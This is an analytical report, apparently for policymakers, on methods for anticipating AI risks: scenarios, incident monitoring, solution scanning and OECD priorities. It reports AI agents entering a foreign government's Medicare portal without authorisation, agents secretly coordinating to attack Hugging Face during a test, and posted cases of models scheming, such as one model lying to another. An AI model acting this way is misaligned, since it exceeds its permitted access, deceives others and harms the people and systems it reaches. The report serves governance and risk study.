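The OECD's scenarios have probably reached the most governments, because the second International AI Safety Report draws on them. In the report, Bengio and colleagues use them to describe the range of technical progress they consider plausible by 2030, from slower to much faster.

This use of scenarios suits a synthesis because a single estimate would hide how much experts disagree, while a range helps ministers avoid relying on one outcome. But a range of technical progress covers only one axis of the hospital team's grid. The outcome of an attack on a hospital also depends on what governments do, and a team that makes no specific policy recommendations has little reason to trace each path through to a health ministry's decisions.

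The UN Scientific Panel's short-, medium- and long-term developments are more like stages on one path than alternative futures. Scenarios would help a government work out what would happen if AI agents never reached the last stage, or reached it before anyone had dealt with the earlier ones.

### Weaknesses of the method

#### Vivid stories

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, the leading AI company's giant training run succeeds. A rival catches up within four months and publishes its model. Outsiders break the model's safeguards, businesses ignore the warnings, and hackers overwhelm shops, logistics networks and town halls. Each of these six steps is believable, but if each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole scenario would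 be 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

Scenario builders usually say that they are not making predictions. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each path and the decisions leading to it. This avoids false precision, but readers will form an impression of the probabilities anyway, and they will probably overestimate the likelihood of the best-written story. The think tank also published graphs of computing power and research automation for each scenario. It based the numbers on the stories, so they help readers compare scenarios but provide no evidence for any of them.

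Asking forecasters about the signs of a scenario would be a better safeguard than asking about the whole scenario, because it is easier to check whether insurers have withdrawn their cover by a certain date than whether "every hospital for itself" has come true.

Another common reply is that governments often prepare for events without agreeing on their probability. A review for the American research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a crisis over Taiwan. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They are right about the need for a plan, but their argument doesn't help a government divide a budget, because it applies to any sufficiently terrible scenario. At some point,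 governments have to base spending on probability, at least roughly.

#### Who is in the room

At the Ottawa workshop, one group discussed a superintelligence under American control, and another discussed the same technology under Chinese control. The first group debated whether it might solve most of the world's problems. The second identified no benefits, and some of its members called this future "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants in Beijing would probably have reached the opposite conclusions, and participants in Nairobi might have disliked both futures equally.

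The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct ties to industry from its scenario exercise to avoid commercial influence, but this also excluded the people who know most about unreleased systems. No choice of participants is neutral, but outsiders can still correct a team's assumptions. The think tank originally expected an AI arms race to end in acute conflict, but its experts considered a long, tense standoff just as relevant, and the final version includes both endings. A scanning team could go further by giving the same list of drivers to two very different groups and comparing the scenarios they write.

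#### Borrowed forecasts and late signs

Scenario builders often take their assumptions about AI progress from forecasts, so their scenarios inherit the weaknesses of forecasting. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, is still immature. No long-range forecast has reached its target date, so nobody can tell which forecasters are well calibrated, and outsiders have rarely tested the most influential models. The companies with the boldest forecasts are often the largest investors, so their spending is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

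Definitions also greatly affect scenarios. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two teams could both write a scenario in which "AGI arrives in 2030" but imagine worlds that are decades apart in economic change.

The review by Sarma and colleagues is limited as evidence about scenarios. It deals mainly with quantitative forecasts and is not a systematic review of the literature. Language models wrote most of the text, which the researchers then checked, removing some references to papers that did not exist. The review is a useful guide to the arguments, but the researchers did not test whether scenarios improve decisions.

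They recommend clear triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn that if progress is very fast, there may be too little time between a sign and its consequences for scenario builders to revise their plans. Only the AI companies can properly measure the second trigger, so outsiders need signs that they can see for themselves. Some precautions shouldn't wait for any sign. The hospital team, for instance, could test this year whether wards can work from paper records, because that would help in all four of its scenarios.

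#### Few checks afterwards

It is almost impossible to prove a set of scenarios wrong. If the set ranges from complete stagnation to superintelligence, something in it will resemble whatever happens. Defenders answer that scenarios are for practice, and that a fire drill hasn't failed if there is no fire. That is fair, but practice is only useful if it changes how people behave, and showing this would require a follow-up study of the officials who read the scenarios. It is much easier to compare scenarios that give dates with what actually happened, and enough time has passed to try it.

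### Late 2026 and the earlier scenarios

Events up to November 2026 most resemble Cass-Beggs and da Mota's "Precarious Precipice". In this scenario, set in 2030, AI keeps improving quickly without reaching AGI, agents carry out tasks that take experts hours or days, and specialists disagree about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up. Part of it came much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report a December 2025 estimate by METR that a new model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take people nearly five hours. Later models have gone further. Other parts have not happened, including millions of humanoid robots at work and massive job losses.

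The UK government's scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI" comes closest to the Hugging Face breach. In it, autonomous agents pursue their goals with little regard for side effects, and some hijack other people's data and computing power to do so. This was somewhat prescient in 2023, when agents often got stuck in loops. But in the scenario, open-source developers release the agents to the public in the late 2020s, whereas the real agents came from a leading company's own tests. If a government had used the scenario to design controls on open-source releases, those controls would not have applied to the company's tests.

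The political reaction looks a little like the start of the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario, in which a major incident called the Nova Breach interrupts AI progress in late 2027. The scenario ends in either a system of licensed development or an unstable pause. The real breach came more than a year earlier than the fictional one, and governments responded with a summit that was not meant to negotiate rules. It is too early to tell whether the resemblance will last.

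The think tank's Plateau scenario has been the least accurate. In it, progress levels off and investors lose interest in ever-larger models by late 2026, but neither has happened.

These matches deserve only modest weight, because the three exercises together contain 20 different endings and a few would fit recent events by luck. The misses are probably more useful. The UK and Canadian scenarios both placed highly capable agents several years too late, much as the biological engineering panel did with vaccine platforms. A team using older scenarios should therefore trust the order of events more than the dates.

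### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants act out a scenario, usually as officials or company leaders. The organisers reveal the story in stages, so participants have to make decisions before they know how it ends. This makes it harder to avoid awkward questions, such as who is allowed to order a shutdown in the middle of the night.

The outcome of a scenario exercise depends heavily on how the organisers set it up. RAND ran a series of exercises in 2024 about the aftermath of AGI, and according to Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Participants given two weeks will offer different advice from those given two years, so it makes sense to run the same exercise with both timeframes.

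In March 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference ran a well-documented biosecurity scenario exercise for 19 senior figures from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. In the scenario, terrorists used an engineered strain of monkeypox to cause a pandemic that began in May 2022. By coincidence, a real monkeypox outbreak spread to many countries that month, but it was not engineered and killed far fewer people.

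The exercise was more useful for finding a gap between institutions. The World Health Organization investigates natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but no international body was clearly responsible for investigating an outbreak of unknown origin. The organisers proposed a new mechanism to do this. An attack by an AI agent could raise the same problem if nobody knew at first whether a criminal, a state or a failed test was behind it.

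## Monitoring incidents and publications

Unlike scenarios, monitoring deals with incidents that have already happened. A scanning team can follow incident databases, company disclosures, news and scientific papers every day, and software can do much of the reading. But the team can only find an incident if someone noticed it, recognised AI's role and told others.

| Source | What enters it | What it mostly misses |
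|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mainly news articles that volunteers submit and editors check | Incidents its contributors never read about |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News events that language models classify as harmful or potentially harmful | Anything the news media did not cover |
| Developers' and evaluators' reports | What these organisations looked for, found and chose to publish | Incidents that nobody looked for or that companies kept private |
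| Mandatory reports to regulators | Serious incidents under European and some American laws | Most AI systems and most countries; regulators need not publish the reports |
| Public posts by users | Screenshots and shared conversations | Failures that users did not see or did not post |
| Scientific papers | Effects that researchers have studied | Recent events, and places with few researchers |

### How the databases work

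The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 84% came from 123 named contributors, most of whom sent in articles they happened to read. Human editors check what goes in, but the collection still partly reflects the reading habits of a small group.

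The OECD's monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the material comes from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one checks the rest. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this screening each day, and the OECD puts the number that pass at around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD does not verify the articles.

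Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. A single death may therefore produce several entries if newspapers cover it again when the family sues and when the case is settled. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. They estimate that about 4 million American conversations that year fitted the same description. An official who relied on the number of entries would have overstated the number of reported cases about 25-fold and missed nearly all of the conversations.

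### Language and country

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record must survive. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. Disadvantages at each filter multiply, so an incident that is half as likely as another to pass each one is 64 times less likely to be in the database.

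A shocking answer from an American chatbot is easily reported, because the user can post it and journalists like such stories. A credit-scoring model that penalised people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, would be less likely to be reported. Each borrower would see only a refusal, and the lender might replace the model before anyone noticed the pattern. The East African mobile-money scam that the UN Panel described could go unreported for similar reasons.

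These gaps are hard to correct for afterwards. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, used three databases that rely mostly on English-language reports. The researchers did not record each incident's location, so they could not say which regions were missing. They also expect to have undercounted slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a single event for a journalist to report. None of the incidents included a child's own account.

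Mandatory reporting would help, but aviation shows that it leaves gaps too. Countries have investigated air accidents under international rules for decades, yet only 57% of the 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, according to figures in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). Some states lack the capacity to investigate. Pilots in Greece told researchers that fear of blame discouraged reporting of lesser incidents.

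AI has no comparable system. The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but mainly for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few leading developers and the most serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which is about India, attributes under-reporting in critical infrastructure to voluntary participation. It proposes adding AI incidents to the country's existing telecommunications rules instead of waiting for a general AI law.

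### What companies disclose

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot study incidents that developers record only internally. US securities law offers a rare way to check what companies make public, because it requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. In half of the cases, neither the earlier nor the later filings mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

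In one of the missing cases, which crossed a border, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no matching type of risk in its filings before or after. The law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and lost readers in Turkey probably make little difference to Alphabet's profits, so the omission was not necessarily a breach. For the same reason, a scanning team is unlikely to learn much about harm abroad from such filings.

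Companies that publish more can also look worse than their competitors. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, so Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's rate to the whole industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the incidents in a company's reports also depend partly on how much it invests in detecting them. A sudden rise in one developer's figures may only mean that it hired more investigators.

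### What rising counts mean

A rising number of incidents may show that AI is becoming more dangerous, or only that more people are using it. In the self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans' chatbot conversations about self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers give only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, because the estimates are so rough.

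The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* shows that reported incidents are increasing, but their share of all AI-related news events has stayed stable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the coverage into 14 themes, some of which are gaining share while others lose it. A theme may lose coverage because the problem is shrinking or because journalists have lost interest in it.

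For horizon scanning, the first incident of an unfamiliar kind is usually more useful than the total number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method for estimating trends will not identify new ways that AI causes harm.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. These systems included a foreign government's portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

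| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gains access to the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of the access | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | The Australian government learns of it from outside | 84 |

OpenAI did not know about the access for more than half of the 84 days. The government found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes as too slow for an emergency. A similar deadline in Australia could have shortened only the second delay, because OpenAI could not have reported the access before noticing it.

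This case easily meets the test for a transnational risk because Australian officials could secure their own portal but could not stop an American company's agent at its source or search the developer's records for other victims.

The Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July became public much sooner, partly because Hugging Face itself disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Interactions among AI systems had been the lowest-rated harm in the UN's 2024 survey, although the attack came after the 18-month period the survey covered. Hugging Face is an American company too, but developers in many countries keep their models and data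 there.

The Medicare access came 23 days before the Hugging Face attack, but the Australian government learned of the access about two months after the attack. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the access in June, the report would have been a weak signal that agents could get into systems they were not supposed to enter. It might not have prevented the July attack, but it would have given other organisations a reason to check their systems.

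Databases often do not preserve the order of events. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents, and used the database's date for the rest. A scanning team should record when an incident happened, when the developer learned of it and when the victim did. It should also record both the developer's country and the victim's, because it cannot identify cross-border cases later without them.

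Two cases cannot show how often agents enter foreign systems. OpenAI eventually identified the agents as its own in both cases, but a less careful developer might have had similar incidents without noticing.

### Searching public posts

Users sometimes publish evidence of AI incidents long before journalists write about them, including small incidents that few newspapers would cover. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X for signs of AI systems scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals their users or developers did not intend. From over 183,000 screenshots and shared conversations, they identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. In one example, a user wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus had lied to Google's Gemini, which was refusing to transcribe a video.

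Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject does not fully explain the increase. Wider use of AI agents may explain much of the rest.

X has its own biases because it attracts software developers and people who already worry about AI safety. Screenshots can also be fake. Searching it can produce a signal within minutes, faster than any news-based database can, but only for failures that a user sees; the staff of the Medicare portal, for example, would have had no conversation to post.

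### Automated scanning of news and papers

Public health agencies have long scanned the news for early signs of danger. Miles and colleagues report that in 2018 a British team spent half of each day searching nearly 100 online sources for rumours of disease. The UK Health Security Agency has since used language models to scan world news from a source that covers more than 100 languages. The models remove duplicate reports and summarise which disease or symptom appeared, where and when.

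These are sensible tasks for a model because an analyst can check each summary against the original article. The same approach could help an AI scan find local reports in languages that nobody on the team speaks. But it cannot find information that nobody publishes. The earliest reports of COVID-19 came from individual doctors in Wuhan, when the authorities were not acknowledging the problem. Miles and colleagues give no figures for how many outbreaks the automated system caught early or missed, so the main argument for it is the time it saves.

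Software can help review scientific papers too. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) used an AI-assisted review of more than 8,500 publications, and experts then examined each of its eight subjects in depth. Collecting and analysing the literature still took from November 2024 to June 2025. The editors had largely chosen the subjects in advance, which suits a review, but a horizon scan should also look for papers that fit none of its categories.

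An automated filter may discard exactly those unfamiliar items. A team can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the rejects. Suppose the OECD's models keep 10 of 1,000 events a day, and an analyst reads 20 randomly chosen rejects each day. If 2 of the 200 rejects read over ten days are relevant, the models are probably missing about 10 relevant events a day, as many as they keep.

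### AI agents as foresight participants

Language models can also propose risks. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, a study for the human–computer interaction conference CHI 2026. They used four products: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that connects people seeking assisted dying with providers.

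The researchers used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants name the direct consequences of a development, then the consequences of those, for three rounds. Six AI agents worked separately, using the same small language model but with different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic. The team ran the exercise 30 times for each product and used language models to separate risks from benefits and remove duplicates. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the exercise individually, some with AI help. Another 290 experts rated the risks without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed them, and seven senior specialists discussed the agents' suggestions in interviews.

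#### Breadth

The agents produced 27 to 47 distinct risks per product, compared with 7 to 17 from experts working without AI. The raters considered 93% of the agents' risks systemic, meaning that they could affect society widely. For risks that people proposed without help, the share was mostly below half. The agents also mentioned some political and economic effects, which the people left out entirely. Several of the senior specialists liked having a list to react to instead of starting from nothing.

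This advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The agents' instructions defined a systemic consequence, so they wrote about society as a whole. Experts who could ask an AI for suggestions produced 23 to 32 risks, nearly as many as the agents, although fewer of these were systemic. The number of new ideas from the agents also levelled off after about 20 runs.

#### Judgement

People proposed fewer risks than the agents did, but the raters thought the people's risks were more likely and more severe. The senior specialists also set aside some of the agents' ideas. One complained that data breaches could happen with any AI product, and another doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

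The specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being harmed and the information never reached the school or the police. Another expected a grey market in pharmaceuticals to develop around the assisted-dying app. A regulator could investigate either of these risks, but could do very little with the agents' warning that trust in educational institutions would collapse.

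#### Limits

All four products offer some form of personal support, so the study provides little evidence about how well agents would identify the risks of cyberattacks or failures of shared infrastructure. The agents proposed few technical risks and no environmental ones. Fröhling and colleagues also looked only at how people use a product, leaving out dangers from the underlying model's abilities. Nobody can yet check the ratings against events.

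### Old risks in new words

A language model learns from existing text, so it tends to list risks that many people have already described. Suppose 10,000 documents in its training data discuss AI risks, and three of them mention agents trading login credentials. If the model listed risks in proportion to how often they appeared, a list of 100 would have about a 3% chance of including that one. Real models are not this simple, but they will rarely list a risk that hardly anyone has written about. Without access to newer material, they also cannot cover events after their training data ends.

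Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that such models rework what people have already anticipated, although elsewhere they claim that their agents uncovered risks nobody had categorised before. The ratings fit the more modest statement better. The agents' average novelty score ranged from 2.64 out of 5 for the companion chatbot to 2.99 for the griefbot. People's ideas scored even lower, so asking experts to brainstorm alone in front of a screen does not solve the problem.

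Miles and colleagues had a similar experience when they asked Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which weak signals could warn of a disease outbreak, and then which could show that it would spread further. The two answers were practically identical and listed familiar indicators, such as school absences and drug sales. They also asked a chatbot to imitate a panel of experts voting on the cause of the next pandemic. It gave bacteria many more votes than a real panel in Brazil did, as the real experts overwhelmingly expected a virus. Miles and colleagues suggest using this difference to get a real panel to explain its reasoning, though the invented votes are not evidence of what experts think.

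Asking a model which of this week's incident reports fit no known category would be safer than asking it to propose risks, because a person can check the answer against the reports. A team that still wants a model to propose risks could first test one that has no internet access and whose training data end before June 2026. The team can ask it for the 20 most important new risks from AI agents and see whether any resembles the Medicare case. Human experts cannot take this test fairly, because they already know what happened.

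## Identifying solutions

A government that learns that a foreign company's AI agent has entered one of its systems also needs to know how it can respond. Some foresight exercises therefore identify possible responses as well as risks. The international assessments leave room for this work because they do not choose policies for governments.

Without a list of responses, officials tend to consider whatever comes to mind first, and even a careful comparison leaves out the options they didn't think of. *Innovative Approaches to Option Generation* (Jones, Kelly et al., 2009) found this problem in British transport planning. Local authorities had sophisticated methods for comparing options but hardly any for thinking of them, and most of the 11 authorities surveyed compared only two or three options when they drew up a strategy.

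### Solution scanning

In *Solution scanning as a key policy tool*, Sutherland, Gardner and colleagues (2014) proposed listing all known responses to a problem before considering the evidence for them or how practical they are. They argue that policymakers and researchers usually go straight from choosing a problem to reviewing evidence. In one review of diversified farming, for example, the reviewers left out options such as keeping fewer animals on the same land, because listing options was not their main purpose.

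The 14 researchers tried the method on nine services that nature provides, including pollination, clean water and protection from natural hazards. A specialist wrote the first list for each service. The others added to it by email, asked colleagues what was missing and sent a near-final draft to outside experts. They listed 296 options in the end, which they grouped by service and habitat.

Grouping the options showed that the list had 124 for farmland but only two for the sea. This may be because people already manage farmland heavily and can easily change how they do it, or because the team, mostly from western European institutions, knew less about the sea. Grouping also made overlaps and conflicts easier to see. For example, measures against soil loss helped with eight of the nine services. But the list includes both thinning a forest, which protects it from bark beetles, and leaving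 it unthinned, which protects it from root rot, so a forester has to decide which threat is bigger.

Evidence and feasibility come in only at the next stage. Reviewers assess how well the promising options work, and decision-makers drop those that are too expensive or don't suit local conditions. They then carry out the rest and monitor the results. This order leaves a record of which options they dropped and when, so others can challenge the choice.

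#### A scan during a pandemic

Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *A solution scan of societal options to reduce transmission and spread*, applied the method to COVID-19, a crisis that was changing as quickly as AI does. They started in March 2020 and published a first list of 275 ways to slow the spread of the virus. Press coverage brought in suggestions from officials and the public, and by August 2021 the list had grown to 519. They read research papers, official guidance and newspapers in at least seven languages, and asked for ideas on social media. A solution scan can therefore include responses that nobody has published on, just as a horizon scan can include unpublished risks.

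Some options on the list might backfire. Closing pubs earlier, for instance, could increase infections if customers all leave at once and crowd together outside. The team did exclude ideas without any credible evidence, such as destroying 5G phone masts, so even a scan that doesn't judge its options needs someone to decide which ideas are too absurd to include.

To show how a user would shorten the list, the researchers imagined a museum that wanted to reopen. They chose ten relevant and practical options, including timed tickets, one-way routes and separate entrances and exits. The museum would then have to check whether each one worked, what it cost and whether visitors would comply. Common sense is a poor substitute for evidence at this stage. For example, paying adults to attend literacy classes can reduce attendance.

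The best evidence that solution scans are useful comes from a study that Sutherland and colleagues cite. The 92 conservation practitioners in the study knew only 57% of the options that a scan had found for a problem they were responsible for. Knowing the rest would not necessarily have led them to a better decision, but they could hardly have chosen options they didn't know about.

### Backcasting and testing against scenarios

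Backcasting starts with a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. Suppose governments want every state, by 2030, to learn within a day that a foreign AI agent has entered one of its systems. They would need to rehearse the notification procedure in 2029, and before that legally require developers to report incidents by 2028 and agree in 2027 on which incidents count and whom to call. This gives the steps an order and deadlines, which a solution scan does not. But everyone has to agree on the goal first, and planners may overlook good options that serve other goals.

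Testing options against scenarios means asking how well each would work in several different futures. *Scenario Planning*, a guide from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, treats finding options that are robust across scenarios as a key part of the method. The five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* were meant for the same purpose.

Testing doesn't produce any options itself, so it works best after a solution scan. Backcasting can then help to schedule the options that pass.

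### A worked example: AI agents that cross borders

Suppose a team is looking for ways to respond to AI agents that enter computer systems in other countries without authorisation, as happened in 2026. It could take containment standards from the scientists' letter of October 2026 and model a shared severity scale on the one for nuclear and radiological events. It could also draw on a meeting of experts at the OECD (2024), where one member compared companies that rent out computing power to banks, which can suspend an account after a suspicious card payment.

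The team then tests eight options against three scenarios:

- **Cooperation:** A few companies run the most capable agents on their own servers, and governments help one another after an incident.
- **Rivalry:** The same few companies run the agents, but the developer's government and the victim's government are hostile to each other.
- **Open agents:** Anyone can download a highly capable agent and run it on a rented server. Governments cooperate, but no company controls the copies.

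An option scores 2 if it would greatly reduce the harm, 1 if it would help somewhat and 0 if it would make almost no difference. The scores are rough judgements, for illustration only.

| Purpose | Response | Cooperation | Rivalry | Open agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Containment standards for tests of agents that can hack, including checks on their outside connections | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prevent | Likely victims patch their systems and practise working without them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
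| Communicate | A contact point in every country, with staff on duty day and night | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Communicate | Incident notification: a government tells the affected state within a day of learning of an incident | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Communicate | A shared severity scale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | Developers shut down agents at a foreign government's request | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | Cloud companies suspend customers whose agents attack others | 0 | 0 | 2 |
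| Repair | Developers are liable for damage abroad | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only contact points and preparation by likely victims help in all three scenarios. Even hostile governments may want a way to tell each other that an attack was an accident. They would be much less willing to report their own companies' failures, and they would probably grade each other's incidents more harshly than their own. Preparation needs no foreign help, but it scores only 1 because the victim's country can't stop the agent at its source.

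Three options each work in only one scenario. Liability and shutdown on request both depend on a developer that controls its agents and a government willing to enforce the rules. Suspension by cloud companies would help only with open agents, because in the other scenarios the developers use their own servers.

Adding up the scores would hide these differences. Containment standards, notification and preparation all total 3, but only preparation helps in every scenario. The total also treats the scenarios as equally likely. If the team gave Cooperation a 60% chance and the others 20% each, shutdown on request would average 1.2 and preparation 1.0, even though shutdown on request fails in two of the three scenarios. A government that trusts those probabilities should put the shutdown agreement first. Otherwise, it has good reason to start with preparation.

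Scoring the options separately also leaves out how much they depend on one another. Notification needs a contact point to receive it, and a severity scale would settle which incidents governments have to report. Notification also depends on the developer noticing the incident, which took OpenAI at least 44 days in the Medicare case. The checks on outside connections in the containment standards might have shortened that delay.

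Each row also covers several designs, which the team could list by morphological analysis, as scenario builders do. Notification could come from the developer, the cloud company or the victim, within a day or a week, and go to the affected state alone or to all states. That makes 12 versions, or 10 without the two in which victims alert only their own government. Jones and colleagues describe a similar planning tool for road charges that rules out unworkable combinations, such as a paper-based system with prices that vary by time of day.

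### The OECD's risks and policies

The OECD and its Expert Group on AI Futures produced a well-known list of responses to AI risks. According to the OECD's summary of the group's first meeting in July 2023, the group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries, including Bengio, government officials and staff of leading AI companies. The OECD planned from the start to take stock of possible risks, benefits and policies, set priorities, explore scenarios, look for gaps and end with recommendations.

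To set priorities, the experts rated 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions) from 0 to 10 for importance and "actionability", according to the OECD's (2024) summary of the second meeting. Importance combined the size of an item's effects with their probability. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, ideally over the next 10 to 20 years, if they had the political will. OECD staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

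This definition of actionability fits some transnational risks poorly. An agreement that needs a rival's signature will tend to score low, because like-minded countries can't achieve it alone. The experts were also told to assume political will, although a lack of it is often the main obstacle to an international agreement. Some members worried that people had favoured subjects they already knew, and asked the OECD to explain that a low actionability score meant an item was difficult, not unimportant.

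The staff then used a method close to backcasting. They took the top 20% of items for importance and kept those in the upper half for actionability. They turned these into desirable futures, such as one where many people share the benefits of AI, and undesirable ones, such as one where competition between countries weakens safety. The plan was to use scenarios at the next meeting to identify policies that would lead towards the desirable futures and away from the undesirable ones. But backcasting is especially useful for goals that look out of reach, and the actionability filter probably removed some of those.

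By June 2024, the lists contained 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), published that November, kept ten of each and reviewed what governments were already doing. The table follows the summary in OECD's *AI's potential futures*. The policies in the table do not correspond to the risks beside them.

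| Ten priority risks | Ten policy priorities |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses ("red lines") |
| Races between companies and countries | Disclosure of how developers build and test AI |
| AI with misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| Concentration of power | Action against competitive races |
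| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in AI safety research |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Governments unable to keep up with AI | A stronger civil society |
| Opaque systems and weak accountability | Action against concentration of power |
| Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits of AI |

Cyberattacks come first among the risks but, unlike races and concentrated power, have no policy of their own. None of the ten policies is mainly about what governments should do during an incident. The priorities are also much broader than the options in Sutherland's scans, which include measures a manager can carry out immediately, such as putting up a one-way sign in a museum. A minister who wants a stronger civil society still has to work out what to do. Officials looking for specific measures would probably get more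 from the 66 options than from the final ten.

### Research responses in the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus* lists research that could make AI safer, grouped into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. A planning committee that included Song and Bengio drafted it from the first International AI Safety Report and more than ten other sources on research priorities. The committee revised the draft after receiving comments from people from 11 countries who attended a conference on 26 April 2025.

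To address AI agents that cross borders, the Consensus suggests research on more reliable tests, secure facilities for running them, and ways to monitor AI systems after release. It does not cover contact points or notification between states because Song and colleagues limited it to technical research. They acknowledge that technical solutions alone won't be enough.

The Consensus also identifies research that competitors would have an interest in sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Its examples include verification methods and carefully defined thresholds for unacceptable risk. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese research institutions, so both sides have at least some interest in such exchanges. Such cooperation might survive the Rivalry scenario better than notification would, because each side gains from it without admitting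 a failure.

But Song and colleagues were looking for points of broad agreement, so they may have left out promising research that participants disagreed about, which a solution scan would include.

### From recommendation to decision

A limited search found no government decision that anyone has traced to one of the OECD's ten policy priorities. The European Union adopted its bans on certain uses of AI before the OECD published its report recommending red lines, although the bans took effect three months after the report, in February 2025. A European Commission official belonged to the expert group from the beginning, so ideas could have passed between the EU and the group earlier, in either direction.

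There is better evidence that the group's scenarios reached officials. The OECD's (2025) summary of the November 2024 meeting describes them as a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance. This does not show that the scenarios influenced any decisions.

At the same November meeting, the experts agreed that scenarios were one of their strengths and suggested new ones about AI capabilities. In March 2025, they discussed a detailed study of capabilities (OECD, 2025). OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) then set out the four scenarios that Bengio's team used in the second International AI Safety Report. The influence of the OECD's policy recommendations is much harder to trace.

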